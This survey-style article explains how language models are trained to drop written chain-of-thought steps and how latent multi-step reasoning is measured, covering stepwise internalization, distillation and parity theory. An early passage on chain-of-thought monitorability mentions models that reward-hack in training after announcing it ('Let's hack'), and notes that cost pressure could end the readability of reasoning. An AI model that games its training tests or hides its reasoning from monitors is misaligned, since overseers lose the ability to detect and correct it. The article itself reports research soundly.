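# Internalizing chain-of-thought and latent multi-step reasoning in language models

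## Reasoning with and without written steps

Large language models answer many questions correctly more often when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT). For example, when asked "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?", a model might write that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, then answer "radon". A model that answers immediately must either work out the age without writing it down or reach "radon" some other way.

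Since 2023, researchers have tried to train models to stop writing out reasoning steps while still answering correctly. Others have studied whether models without this training already combine facts or plan ahead internally, and how reliably they do so.

The Tesla question is slightly reworded from one in Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, which built a test set of similar questions. Each fact lookup in such a chain is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. The unstated answer that links the hops, here 86, is called the bridge entity, whether it is a number, a person or a place. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single lookups right, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason in writing first. Its predecessor, Opus 4, was better at answering immediately, but got only 17% of the two-hop questions right that way. The difficulty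 lies in chaining the facts without writing anything down, since missing knowledge can hardly explain a gap of that size.

Written steps take time and money, because the model has to run again for every token (a word or piece of a word). In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, to multiply nine-digit numbers. The written steps took 246 tokens and the answer took 19. A version they trained to answer without the steps was 11 times faster and nearly as accurate.

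People can also read a model's written steps. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for automated monitors that scan a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Models that exploit a flaw in their training tests have often written beforehand that they would, in phrases like "Let's hack". But a written chain can omit reasoning that mattered, and models' reasoning may not stay readable. The Frontier Model Forum, in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), says that technical and commercial pressures could end this visibility. Savings like the elevenfold one above are an example of such pressure.

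### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens. Common words are often a single token, but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then refines step by step. The stack usually has 12 to 96 layers or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. After the top layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the next token. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, ending in that prediction.

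Each layer does two things. A feedforward network processes every position separately, and a mechanism called attention brings in information from other positions. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin give, the output of attention at position *i* is a weighted sum:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the vector that arrives from the layer below at position *j*, and the weight *α<sub>ij</sub>* sets how much that position contributes. The condition *j ≤ i* matters most for silent reasoning. It means that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

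In a transformer, the activation at layer 10 and position 7 depends on the layer-9 activations at positions 1 to 7, but not on those at later positions. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, picture the layers stacked vertically and the tokens running left to right, so information can travel up or to the right, but not down. Layer 20 therefore cannot directly use a result that first forms at layer 60, either at the same position or at any later one. In a standard transformer, information from a higher layer can reach a lower one only when the model emits a token, which is added to the input and processed through all the layers on the next pass.

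Suppose an 80-layer model answering the Tesla question computes 86 at layer 50, but the layers that link atomic numbers to elements are around layer 30 (the layer numbers are invented). If the model writes "86", the next forward pass processes that token from the first layer, so the layers around 30 can look up the element. If the model must answer at once, both lookups have to happen in order within one forward pass, and 86 comes too late for the second unless some layer above 50 can also make the link. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have put upper bounds on how long a chain of computation one forward pass can hold.

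When a model answers without written steps, only the first token of the answer is strictly the product of "a single forward pass", though people often describe the whole answer that way. Deng and colleagues illustrate their method with 12 × 34 = 408, which their model prints with the digits reversed, as 8 0 4. Those three tokens take three forward passes, and by the second pass the 8 is part of the input. In nine-digit multiplication, the product is 19 tokens long, so the model can do a good deal of computation between the first digit and the last. A one-word answer like "radon" comes much closer to a single pass, though some models may split even that into several tokens.

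A model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, however many there are. Greenblatt therefore still describes the model as using a single forward pass when hundreds of irrelevant tokens follow the question, since the model wrote none of them.

### Reading and changing activations

If the 86 never appears in the text, evidence for it has to come from the activations, which researchers study mainly with probes, activation patching and steering.

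A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. For the Tesla question, a researcher could record activations on many questions about ages at death, train a probe to predict the age from one layer and position, and test it on people who were not in the training set. A high score shows that the age can be read from those activations, but not whether any later layer uses it. The model might encode Tesla's age simply because his name appeared, and still reach "radon" by a shortcut that skips the intended steps. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recall that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a large amount of information present in activations, and they caution against drawing conclusions from its presence too readily.

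Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features a probe relies on can differ from those that affect a model's output. They took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, and split the model's activations into thousands of component features. Then they removed small groups of features while the model, instructed to deceive, labelled statements true or false. Removing features that had high weight in the probe and to which the output was also sensitive flipped 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing groups of the same size that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random groups flipped 1%. Of the 200 features with the most weight in the probe, only 22 were also among the 200 that most affected the output.

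A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found middle-layer activations that influenced the count even though a probe could barely read it from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the same kind of activation, but that activation had no influence on the answer. The middle-layer result conflicts with *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), which treats readability as necessary but not sufficient for a causal role, a view many researchers probably share. At least for simple linear probes, a low score does not prove that the information is missing or unused.

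Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher copies an activation from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". They run both, then run the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the output stays the same, the information that mattered was somewhere else.

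The equivalent test for the Tesla question would copy in an activation from the same question about Euler, who died at 76, and check whether the answer changes from radon to osmium, element 76. An activation copied at an early layer may contain "Euler" but not his age, and the model would then look up 76 in the layers above. The answer would change, but the experiment would not show whether the model had stored a bridge entity. A stricter version would copy from a question that reaches 76 through an unrelated fact.

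In steering, researchers alter an activation directly instead of copying one from another run. They find a direction in the activations that seems to represent something, often with a probe, and add or suppress it to see what changes. If suppressing the direction for 86 stopped the model from answering "radon" and adding the one for 76 made it answer "osmium", that would be good evidence that the model uses the number to reach its answer. However, a large enough change will disrupt almost any output, so the experimenter has to check that the model still functions normally. Tiwari and colleagues, whose removals raise the same problem, interpreted a change only if the model kept giving valid true-or-false replies. Even a clean result shows what a direction can cause when someone alters it, and the model may not rely on it to the same degree when left alone.

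### Four things with similar names

The terminology is unsettled. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines its subject as multi-step reasoning that leaves no explicit trace in the output. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) covers much the same topic under the name "latent reasoning", from models that have internalized their written steps to models that pass hidden vectors along. Greenblatt uses "latent" to mean only that the model must answer immediately. In the broad sense, latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a model carries out in its activations rather than in text. It can occur in at least three different set-ups. Short written reasoning is often grouped with them, but it belongs in a separate category.

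In the simplest set-up, called the no-CoT condition, an ordinary model must answer without writing anything first. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, the prompt for a set of mathematics problems includes the instruction "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number", and the experimenter starts the model's reply with "Answer:" where the system allows it. For the Tesla question, "Radon" counts as correct, but "The element with atomic number 86 is radon" counts as wrong because the model has written the 86 before giving its answer.

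Implicit chain of thought looks the same from outside as answering without a chain of thought, since the model receives a question and outputs only an answer. The difference is that the model was trained with written steps that were later removed, for instance by stepwise internalization, which deletes them a few tokens at a time. Deng and colleagues reserve the label "No CoT" for models never trained on the steps, while Greenblatt applies it to any test in which the model must answer immediately. The distinction is now less clear because today's large models have all seen enormous amounts of written working, but only implicit chain of thought involves training aimed at producing the answer without it. A no-CoT score therefore means little unless we know how the model was trained. A high score after training on thousands of multiplications is evidence of what models can be trained to do,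 but weaker evidence of what they do without such training.

Some systems instead do extra computation in hidden vectors. The model still runs several times before it answers, but it feeds its final activation back in as the next input rather than emitting a token. On the Tesla question, such a vector could carry the 86 from the late layers back to the early ones without producing any readable text. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* compares the roughly 15 bits in a token with the roughly 40,960 bits in a hidden vector of 2,560 numbers, about 2,700 times as many. These figures measure capacity, and a model may not fill it with useful information. It is also unclear whether people could learn to read these vectors.

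Some reasoning is short but still written out. "86, so radon" takes only a few tokens, but it states the bridge entity and sends it back through every layer, so the model never has to make both lookups in one forward pass. Training that removes only some of the steps also leaves short written reasoning. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small could not internalize all of its steps for eleven-digit multiplication, and its accuracy fell to zero when every step was removed. With some of the steps still written out, it got more than 70% of the products right and ran four times as fast as with all of them.

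## Training a model to drop its written steps

The simplest way to get a model to answer without steps is to fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) on questions and answers alone. This works badly on long calculations. After fine-tuning on 808,000 multiplications with no steps shown, GPT-2 Small got 29% of four-digit products right and 1% of five-digit ones. It got practically all of them right when it was trained to write out its working. Several groups have therefore trained models with written steps and then removed the steps.

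### Copying a teacher's activations

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) introduced implicit chain of thought. As a model writes out its steps, its activations carry information about the intermediate results. A second model that could predict those activations from the question alone would not need to write the steps.

The method uses three models. The teacher is an ordinary model trained to write its steps. If it has *L* layers and writes *T* step tokens, its activations on those tokens form a grid of *L* × *T* vectors. The researchers keep one vector per layer along a diagonal of the grid, with higher layers taken from later tokens. A student model receives these vectors just after the question, in place of its own activations, and learns to produce the answer from them. An emulator then learns to predict the same vectors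 from the question, one in each of its layers. Finally, the researchers connect the emulator to the student and train the pair on questions and answers, without the teacher.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of vectors. On validation problems in four-digit multiplication, the diagonal gave 100%, vectors from a single layer gave at most 84.4%, and those from the first step token gave 29.9%.

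Word problems caused a further difficulty because the same problem can have several correct chains. If someone owns 30 history books and 25 literature books, the written step could be "30 + 25" or "25 + 30". An emulator trained to minimize squared error will predict the average of the two activations, which matches neither chain. The researchers instead had it predict a separate vector and a probability for each possible step token. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, this raised GPT-2 Small's validation accuracy from 11.2% to 20.2%.

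With the full system, GPT-2 Small scored 97% on four-digit multiplication but only 10% on five-digit. GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers instead of 12, scored 96% on five-digit, compared with 2% when trained without steps. Deng, Prasad and colleagues suggested that the smaller model might have too few layers for the calculation. That now looks wrong, since a later method got the same 12-layer model to 95%. On GSM8K, GPT-2 Medium scored 22%, compared with 17% when trained without steps and 44% with written steps.

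The method was cumbersome because it needed three models and extra network components to connect them. The emulator also had to run at test time, so the system was only about 70% as fast as a model that answers directly. Before joint training, the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions into words that resembled the teacher's steps. After joint training, GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on GSM8K had risen from 9.4% to 21.9%, but the translated words no longer made sense.

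### Stepwise internalization

Deng and colleagues' 2024 method starts with a model that writes its steps, then trains it on examples whose steps get gradually shorter. It needs only one model and no copying of activations.

Let *x* be the question, *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z<sub>m</sub>* the tokens of the written steps, and *y* the answer. Training begins with ordinary chain-of-thought fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to minimize the loss

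$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{1:m} \mid x).$$

This makes the steps and the answer together as probable as possible given the question. At training step *t*, the method deletes the first *s(t)* tokens of the chain, and the loss becomes

$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{1+\min(s(t),\,m):m} \mid x).$$

The minimum handles chains shorter than *s(t)*. Once the schedule has used up a chain, the model trains on the question and answer alone.

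For 12 × 34, the written steps are the partial products 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. With the digits reversed, the question is 2 1 × 4 3, the steps are 8 4 + 0 6 3, and the answer is 8 0 4. Reversal puts the lowest digit first, the order in which carries arise.

| Stage | Steps the model learns to write | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
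| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

Stage 1 removes the units digit of 48. The first digit of the model's answer is 8 + 0, so the model now has to work out that 8 without writing it. Stage 2 removes the 4, which is added to 6 to get the second digit. The sum is 10, so the model writes 0 and carries 1. Stage 3 removes only the plus sign. By stage 6, the model has to account for both partial products and the carry while writing only the answer.

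The deletions follow a linear schedule,

$$s(t) = \left\lfloor \Delta \frac{t}{T} \right\rfloor,$$

where *T* is now the number of training steps in an epoch (one pass through the data) and *Δ* is the number of tokens deleted per epoch. For multiplication the researchers set *Δ* to 8. With 808,000 examples in batches of 32, the model gets about 3,150 updates to adjust to each deletion, and a 246-token chain for nine-digit multiplication takes about 31 epochs to disappear.

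Each deletion changes the loss abruptly, and early runs were unstable. The researchers made two additions to deal with this. Their optimizer, AdamW, scales each update using running averages of earlier gradients, and after a deletion these averages describe a loss that no longer applies. They therefore reset the optimizer every time another token goes. They also added what they call removal smoothing, which occasionally deletes a few more tokens than the schedule requires:

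$$s(t)^* = s(t) + o, \qquad P(o) \propto \exp(-\lambda o), \qquad o = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

The probability of no extra deletion is 1 − *e*<sup>−*λ*</sup>, or about 98% with *λ* = 4, the value in all their experiments. In the other 2% of cases, the model gets a little early practice at the next stage.

### Better on multiplication than on word problems

GPT-2 Small trained with stepwise internalization scored 100% on four-digit multiplication, 95% on both five and seven digits, and 99% on nine. The same model trained on the same nine-digit problems without steps got none right. The speedup grows with the length of the chain the model no longer writes, from about sixfold on four-digit problems to elevenfold on nine-digit ones.

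The results on GSM8K are much more mixed. The training set had about 378,000 problems in the same style, most of them generated with GPT-4, and the written steps contained only equations.

| Model | Trained without steps | Stepwise internalization | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

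Without written steps, Mistral 7B recovered a little under half of the accuracy gain those steps had given it. Phi-3 recovered almost none, and Deng and colleagues do not explain why. They point out that Mistral's 51% accuracy beats the 44% that GPT-4 scored when answering directly. But GPT-4 had seen only five examples in its prompt, while Mistral had trained on hundreds of thousands, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model reasons better internally.

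Chain length cannot explain the difference between the two tasks, because a typical GSM8K chain in this data had about 20 tokens, less than a tenth as many as in nine-digit multiplication. A more likely explanation is that every multiplication follows the same procedure, whereas in a word problem the model must first work out which operations to perform. If so, the multiplication results are a poor guide to how much ordinary reasoning a model could internalize.

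A later test of stepwise internalization on GSM8K was less encouraging. *SIM-CoT* (2025), which proposes a different method, uses it as a baseline with LLaMA 3.2 1B and reports 19.0% on GSM8K and 4.4% on GSM-Hard, a version with larger numbers. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports 58.4% on GSM8K for the same model with written steps, after training on the same augmented data. The 19.0% is also well below the 30% that the original paper reported for GPT-2 Small, a far smaller and older model. Researchers often tune a baseline less carefully than their own method, which may explain part of the shortfall. Still, neither this result nor Phi-3's suggests that a stronger base model reliably makes internalization easier.

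### What makes the training fail

On seven-digit multiplication, Deng and colleagues removed or changed one part of the method at a time. Even with the full method, accuracy temporarily dropped to zero during training. Without removal smoothing, accuracy fell to zero after about 50 of the 148 step tokens were removed and never fully recovered. Without the optimizer resets, the same happened at around 100 tokens. Deleting 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8 also kept training from converging.

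Removing tokens from the end of the chain worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. The researchers suspect that the first steps are easier to internalize because the model can spread the work for them across the whole question. The last steps depend on the earlier ones, so if they are removed first, the model has to compute them in the few positions between the remaining chain and the answer.

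The outcome also depends on the random seed. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their seed, and one solved the task while the other failed, so the 99% result does not measure how often the method succeeds. Changing the written steps to add the partial products in a tree did not help. That version reached 95% on nine digits and, like the standard version, failed on eleven once training had removed all the steps.

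A failed run can still produce a useful model if the developer saves a version partway through the deletions. The eleven-digit model that got more than 70% of products right while still writing some steps was one such version.

Long chains require a lot of training, because the number of epochs grows in proportion to the chain's length if training deletes tokens at a fixed rate. The multiplication chains have 46, 74, 148 and 246 tokens for four, five, seven and nine digits, or roughly three times the square of the number of digits. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proposes a faster schedule that removes steps in growing batches.

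### Letting the model choose which steps to skip

Stepwise internalization deletes tokens in a fixed order, even if that cuts a number in half. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead had models produce their own shortened solutions in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* They first fine-tuned a model on complete solutions, adding the instruction "Solve it in n steps" to each question, where *n* was the true number of steps. Then they asked the model to solve the training questions in one or two fewer steps. They kept the solutions that had the requested length and the right answer, mixed them with the complete ones, and retrained the model. After five rounds, they trained a separate model on the final mixture with no instruction about length, to see whether it would skip steps unprompted.

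In one example, the model must isolate *x* in A × B × *x* × C − D/F = 0. Moving one term at a time takes four steps. A two-step solution moves D/F to the other side, then divides by A, B and C at once.

The researchers used equations written in unfamiliar symbols, digit-by-digit addition, and lists of turns after which the model had to give the final direction. On the equations, Llama 2 7B stayed within the lower step limits almost every time from the start, but only 8% of its answers were right with one step fewer and 3% with two. These few correct solutions were enough to start training it on shorter solutions, and eventually more than 90% of the shortened solutions were correct. On the other two tasks, the model at first did not keep to the lower limits, so the researchers had to supply examples in which they had merged or omitted steps.

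On problems like those in training, accuracy stayed above 99% while the solutions became shorter. The average length of Llama 2's solutions fell from 2.86 steps to 1.46 on addition and from 3.19 to 2.43 on the equations, but only from 7.01 to 6.45 on directions.

Skipping steps also helped on problems harder than those in training. The training sums had numbers of up to three digits, and one test required adding a number of that size to one with four to seven digits. Llama 2's score on this test rose from 0.06% to 14%, and the score of phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, rose from 36% to 47%. On the longest lists of turns, Llama 2's score rose from 42% to 52%. Training for more epochs on the complete solutions alone did not produce these gains, so they seem to come from the shortened solutions. Still, 14% is a poor score, and all three tasks are simple and artificial.

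The resulting models still write some steps. Liu and colleagues continued the equation task for nine rounds and allowed up to four skipped steps. By the end, the solutions' length had levelled off.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, use a related approach to train models until they answer without writing any steps. The models track a changing state, such as a running total that wraps around at a fixed number. One of their training schedules gradually widens the gaps between the states the model writes down. Accuracy on inputs from a different distribution than the training data tended to fall as the models wrote down fewer states, whereas Liu and colleagues had found gains on harder problems with some steps left in.

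### Distilling slow procedures into direct answers

Deleting all the steps at once can work for some tasks. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) borrow their terms from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow and deliberate. They use "System 2" for any procedure in which a model generates intermediate text before its answer, including procedures that prompt the model several times.

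"Distilling System 2 into System 1" used Llama-2-70B-chat to answer questions without known answers, using procedures that generate intermediate text, and then discarded that text. For tasks with short answers, it sampled several times and kept the majority answer. For judging tasks, it swapped the order of the two responses and dropped any example where the verdict changed. It then fine-tuned the same model to produce the remaining answers directly from the questions.

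| Task | Slow procedure | Direct answers before | Slow procedure's score | Direct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | Rephrase the question, then answer | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips | Rephrase the question, then answer | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion in the prompt | Rewrite the prompt without the opinion, then answer | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
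| Judging which of two responses is better | Score each criterion separately, then average | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K word problems | Chain of thought | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The trained model beat the slow procedure on three tasks, but not all of this improvement came from internalized reasoning. On the last-letter task, distilling the model's own direct answers with the same majority filter was enough to raise the score from 30% to 69.5%. On coin flips, adding "Flip means reverse" and "Answer the Yes or No question" to the prompt raised the score to 66.8% without any training, so some of the original errors came from misreading the question. The trained models also still wrote about 25 tokens per answer on the last-letter task and 50 on coin flips, so they may have written out some of their reasoning.

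The judging task is a clearer success. The slow procedure generated about 2,100 tokens per example, while the trained model generated only four. The trained model was also more consistent, since swapping the order of the two responses changed its verdict 12% of the time, compared with 57% for the original model and 30% for the slow procedure. But scoring a response on several criteria and averaging the scores does not require a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

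Word problems do need such a chain, and distillation failed on them completely. Yu and colleagues say that GSM8K requires a very different kind of reasoning from the other tasks. That may be right, but they also trained on only 7,461 question-and-answer pairs, and just 57% of the answers were correct. In the stepwise experiments, Mistral 7B reached 38% when trained on answers alone, with about fifty times as many problems. A small amount of noisy data was therefore not enough for distillation, but we don't know how much better it would do with more data.

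### Larger models and broader tasks

*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most successful recent attempt. The researchers trained two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B, to answer a broad range of questions with fixed options in a single forward pass. Each model first reasons in writing, and the researchers record the probability it then gives each option. They then train the model to give the same probabilities at the first token of its answer, without reasoning in writing first. This method needs no answer key or stronger teacher, and it preserves how unsure the model was after reasoning.

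The test set was nearly 11,000 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from a benchmark that combines 36 datasets. Before training, the 27B model scored 73.8% without written reasoning and 79.5% with it. After training, it scored 79.2% in one forward pass, taking about a tenth of a second per question. Without written reasoning, the 4B model improved from 61.4% to 71.9%, slightly above the 70.7% it had scored with written reasoning before training.

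This is a far better recovery than Mistral's on GSM8K, but written reasoning had raised the 27B model's score by less than six points, compared with 30 for Mistral. Most of these questions did not need written reasoning, and choosing from a list is easier than producing a number. Duan and colleagues found that models built for such quick decisions did best when the prompt contained the evidence, and trailed ordinary language models in medicine, finance and law.

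Other recent projects use similar methods. *GLiDE* (2026) trains a teacher on about 6,400 written chains that reach the right answer. It then distils the teacher's probabilities after reasoning, along with those of other teachers, into a model that decides in one pass. *ThinkSwitch* (2026) trains a model on a reasoning model's final answers, without the reasoning. It also keeps the reasoning model, because that model remained consistently better at harder mathematics. The paper cautions that better direct answers do not prove that the trained model performs the same reasoning internally.

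Models can even learn to do long internal searches without first being trained to write out the steps. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, gave models a set of facts and rules and asked for the next step of a proof. They measured a problem's difficulty by its lookahead, the number of steps a model must search ahead to tell the right branch from a wrong one. They started training with a small lookahead and increased it each time accuracy reached 98%.

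With this gradual increase, Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, reached 98% on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. It reached about 45% when trained on the full range from the start. As with token deletion, large jumps worked less well. The model reached a lookahead of 256 when the maximum was raised by 8 at a time, but stalled at 128 when it was raised by 64.

Progress also slowed as the problems got harder. The researchers fitted curves that level off to estimate the highest lookahead each Pythia model could reach, which was 51 for the model with 410 million parameters, 82 for the one with 1.4 billion and 235 for the one with 2.8 billion. The estimate of 82 is fairly secure, since that model had already reached 75. The largest model had reached only 133, so its estimate relies much more on extrapolation.

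Some of the skill carried over to other reasoning tests. On 11 of 14 benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B trained with the gradual increase beat a version trained with the same amount of computation but without the increase. Eight of those differences were statistically significant. The largest gain was on ProofWriter, a test of logical deduction, from 40.6% to 54.9%. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may come from the random seed.

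## Why gradual removal succeeds where direct training fails

GPT-2 Small got no nine-digit products right when Deng and colleagues trained it on answers alone, and 99% right after stepwise internalization. Both times, the same network had to answer without written steps. Some setting of its parameters must therefore carry out the multiplication. Training on answers alone failed to find such a setting, and gradually removing the written steps helps training find one.

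Most of the theory on why gradual removal succeeds concerns k-parity, a task simple enough for proofs. Multiplication is harder to analyze, but researchers have reverse-engineered a small network that learned it.

### Parity as a tree of products

In k-parity, the input is *n* bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. A secret set *S* of *k* positions stays the same throughout, and the label is the product of the bits at those positions:

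$$y = \prod_{j \in S} b_j$$

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) uses parity as a stand-in for reasoning because many reasoning tasks require picking out a few key variables among many distracting ones. In the parity task, the learner sees inputs and labels but not which variables determine the label.

Suppose there are eight bits and the secret positions are 1, 3, 6 and 8. If those bits are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the label can be worked out in pairs:

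- *b*<sub>9</sub> = *b*<sub>1</sub> × *b*<sub>3</sub> = (+1) × (−1) = −1
- *b*<sub>10</sub> = *b*<sub>6</sub> × *b*<sub>8</sub> = (−1) × (+1) = −1
- *b*<sub>11</sub> = *b*<sub>9</sub> × *b*<sub>10</sub> = (−1) × (−1) = +1

The products form a tree, with the secret bits at the bottom and the answer at the top. Writing out the products gives a chain of thought. With 16 secret bits, the tree would have four levels of products, with 8, 4, 2 and 1 from bottom to top.

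### Why answers alone give almost no signal

A learner that has found positions 1, 3 and 6 but not 8 does no better than guessing. The product of its three bits equals the label times *b*<sub>8</sub>, and *b*<sub>8</sub> is −1 half the time, so the learner is right exactly half the time. The same is true of every wrong set of positions, however close it is to the right one.

This is bad for neural networks, because training works by small improvements. It repeatedly adjusts the parameters along the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each of them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, put a bound on how much the gradient can reveal about the target. If the target *h* comes at random from a collection *H* of uncorrelated functions, then at any parameter setting *w*

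$$\mathbb{E}_h \left\| \nabla F_h(w) - \mathbb{E}_{h'} \nabla F_{h'}(w) \right\|^2 \le \frac{G(w)^2}{|H|}.$$

*F<sub>h</sub>* is the loss when *h* is the target, so the left side measures how much the gradient varies from one target to another. On the right, *G*(*w*)<sup>2</sup> limits how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters, and |*H*| is the number of possible targets. Choosing 4 secret positions out of 8 gives 70 possible sets, which may leave enough signal to learn from, but choosing 16 out of 30 gives about 145 million. The gradient is then almost identical for every possible set, and a little numerical noise can hide the difference.

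The bound holds for any architecture, so it also applies to bigger networks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network wide enough to represent every parity function. Once the input reached about 30 bits, the network did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proved a version for finite training sets. If the gradients contain small worst-case errors, a method limited to a certain polynomial number of steps does almost no better than guessing. Worst-case errors are a strong assumption, and the result covers learning from averaged gradients, not every way of learning parity. Gaussian elimination, for example, finds the set from roughly *n* examples, because each labelled example is in effect a linear equation about which bits belong to the set. *Poly-time universality and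 limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that even gradient training can learn parity in polynomial time if it uses very small batches and a specially constructed starting network, which nobody uses to train language models.

When the steps are written out, a model predicting *b*<sub>9</sub> has to find two positions whose product always equals it. For the right pair, the product *b*<sub>9</sub> × *b*<sub>1</sub> × *b*<sub>3</sub> is +1 on every example, whereas for a wrong pair, a product such as *b*<sub>9</sub> × *b*<sub>1</sub> × *b*<sub>4</sub> averages about zero. The gradient contains averages of these triple products, so the right pair stands out. With 30 input bits, the model has to distinguish among 435 pairs instead of 145 million sets.

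Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn every product in the tree from a single gradient update, using slightly more than *n*<sup>2</sup> examples, if it receives the correct earlier products as input during training. In their experiments with 32 secret bits out of 64, a model trained only on the final answer got stuck at chance level almost immediately. It applied its layer 31 times before answering, which is enough serial computation for the task, but it had no useful training signal.

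### Removing the tree one level at a time

Kim and Suzuki's model still has to write out the products at test time. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* proves that training can then remove the written products, using a schedule called Log-ICoT that deletes one level of the tree at a time.

In stage 1 of the eight-bit example, the model trains with *b*<sub>9</sub> and *b*<sub>10</sub> visible, and its first layer learns to compute them from the input. In stage 2, zeros replace both products. The first layer now computes them at the positions where they used to be written, so the second layer can read them there. The second layer only has to find the two positions whose product matches *b*<sub>11</sub>, which is the same kind of easy search as before. The model never has to search over whole sets of secret bits.

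The theorem covers any *k* that is a power of two and grows in proportion to *n*. A transformer with log<sub>2</sub> *k* layers learns the task in log<sub>2</sub> *k* stages, each with one gradient update and slightly more than *n*<sup>2</sup> fresh examples. For 1,024 secret bits, this takes 10 stages, compared with 1,023 if each stage handled only one product.

The proof depends on a heavily simplified transformer:

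- Training changes only the attention weights, which depend on a token's position and not its content. A fixed function takes the place of the feedforward network. It turns the average of two bits into their product, so the model never has to learn to multiply.
- Fixed gates let each layer write only at the positions for its own level of the tree.
- A fixed mask stops each product from drawing on others at its own level or above.
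- After every update, the method rounds the attention weights to whole numbers. This keeps later stages from disturbing layers that have already learned their part.
- The deleted products leave zeros behind as padding. In Deng and colleagues' method, by contrast, the sequence gets shorter.

The gates and the mask give the model the structure of the calculation, which an ordinary transformer would have to learn, though they don't identify the secret bits. The chains also come from someone who already knows the secret set. The model therefore learns how to compute the parity from the written steps, and gradual removal only moves that knowledge into the layers.

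The paper includes one small experiment, with a four-layer model and 16 secret bits out of 30. The loss jumped each time a level was removed, then quickly fell back to nearly zero. After the last stage, the model got every validation example right, and each layer's attention had settled on the two correct inputs for each product at its level.

### A definition of internalization

Tsilivis and colleagues give a formal definition of internalization. Let *h<sub>θ</sub>*(*x*) be the output of a network with parameters *θ* on input *x*. Let *P*(*h<sub>θ</sub>*) be a slower procedure that can run this network any number of times but cannot change its parameters. For a chain of thought, the procedure runs the network *T* times, adds each new token to the input, and returns only the last one. A network with new parameters *θ′* internalizes the procedure if, for every input *x*,

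$$h_{\theta'}(x) = P(h_\theta)(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Time}_{h_{\theta'}}(x) < \mathrm{Time}_{P(h_\theta)}(x).$$

Both networks must belong to the same family, which distinguishes internalization from distilling one kind of model into another. The outputs don't have to be correct, and the new network may compute them in a completely different way from the old one.

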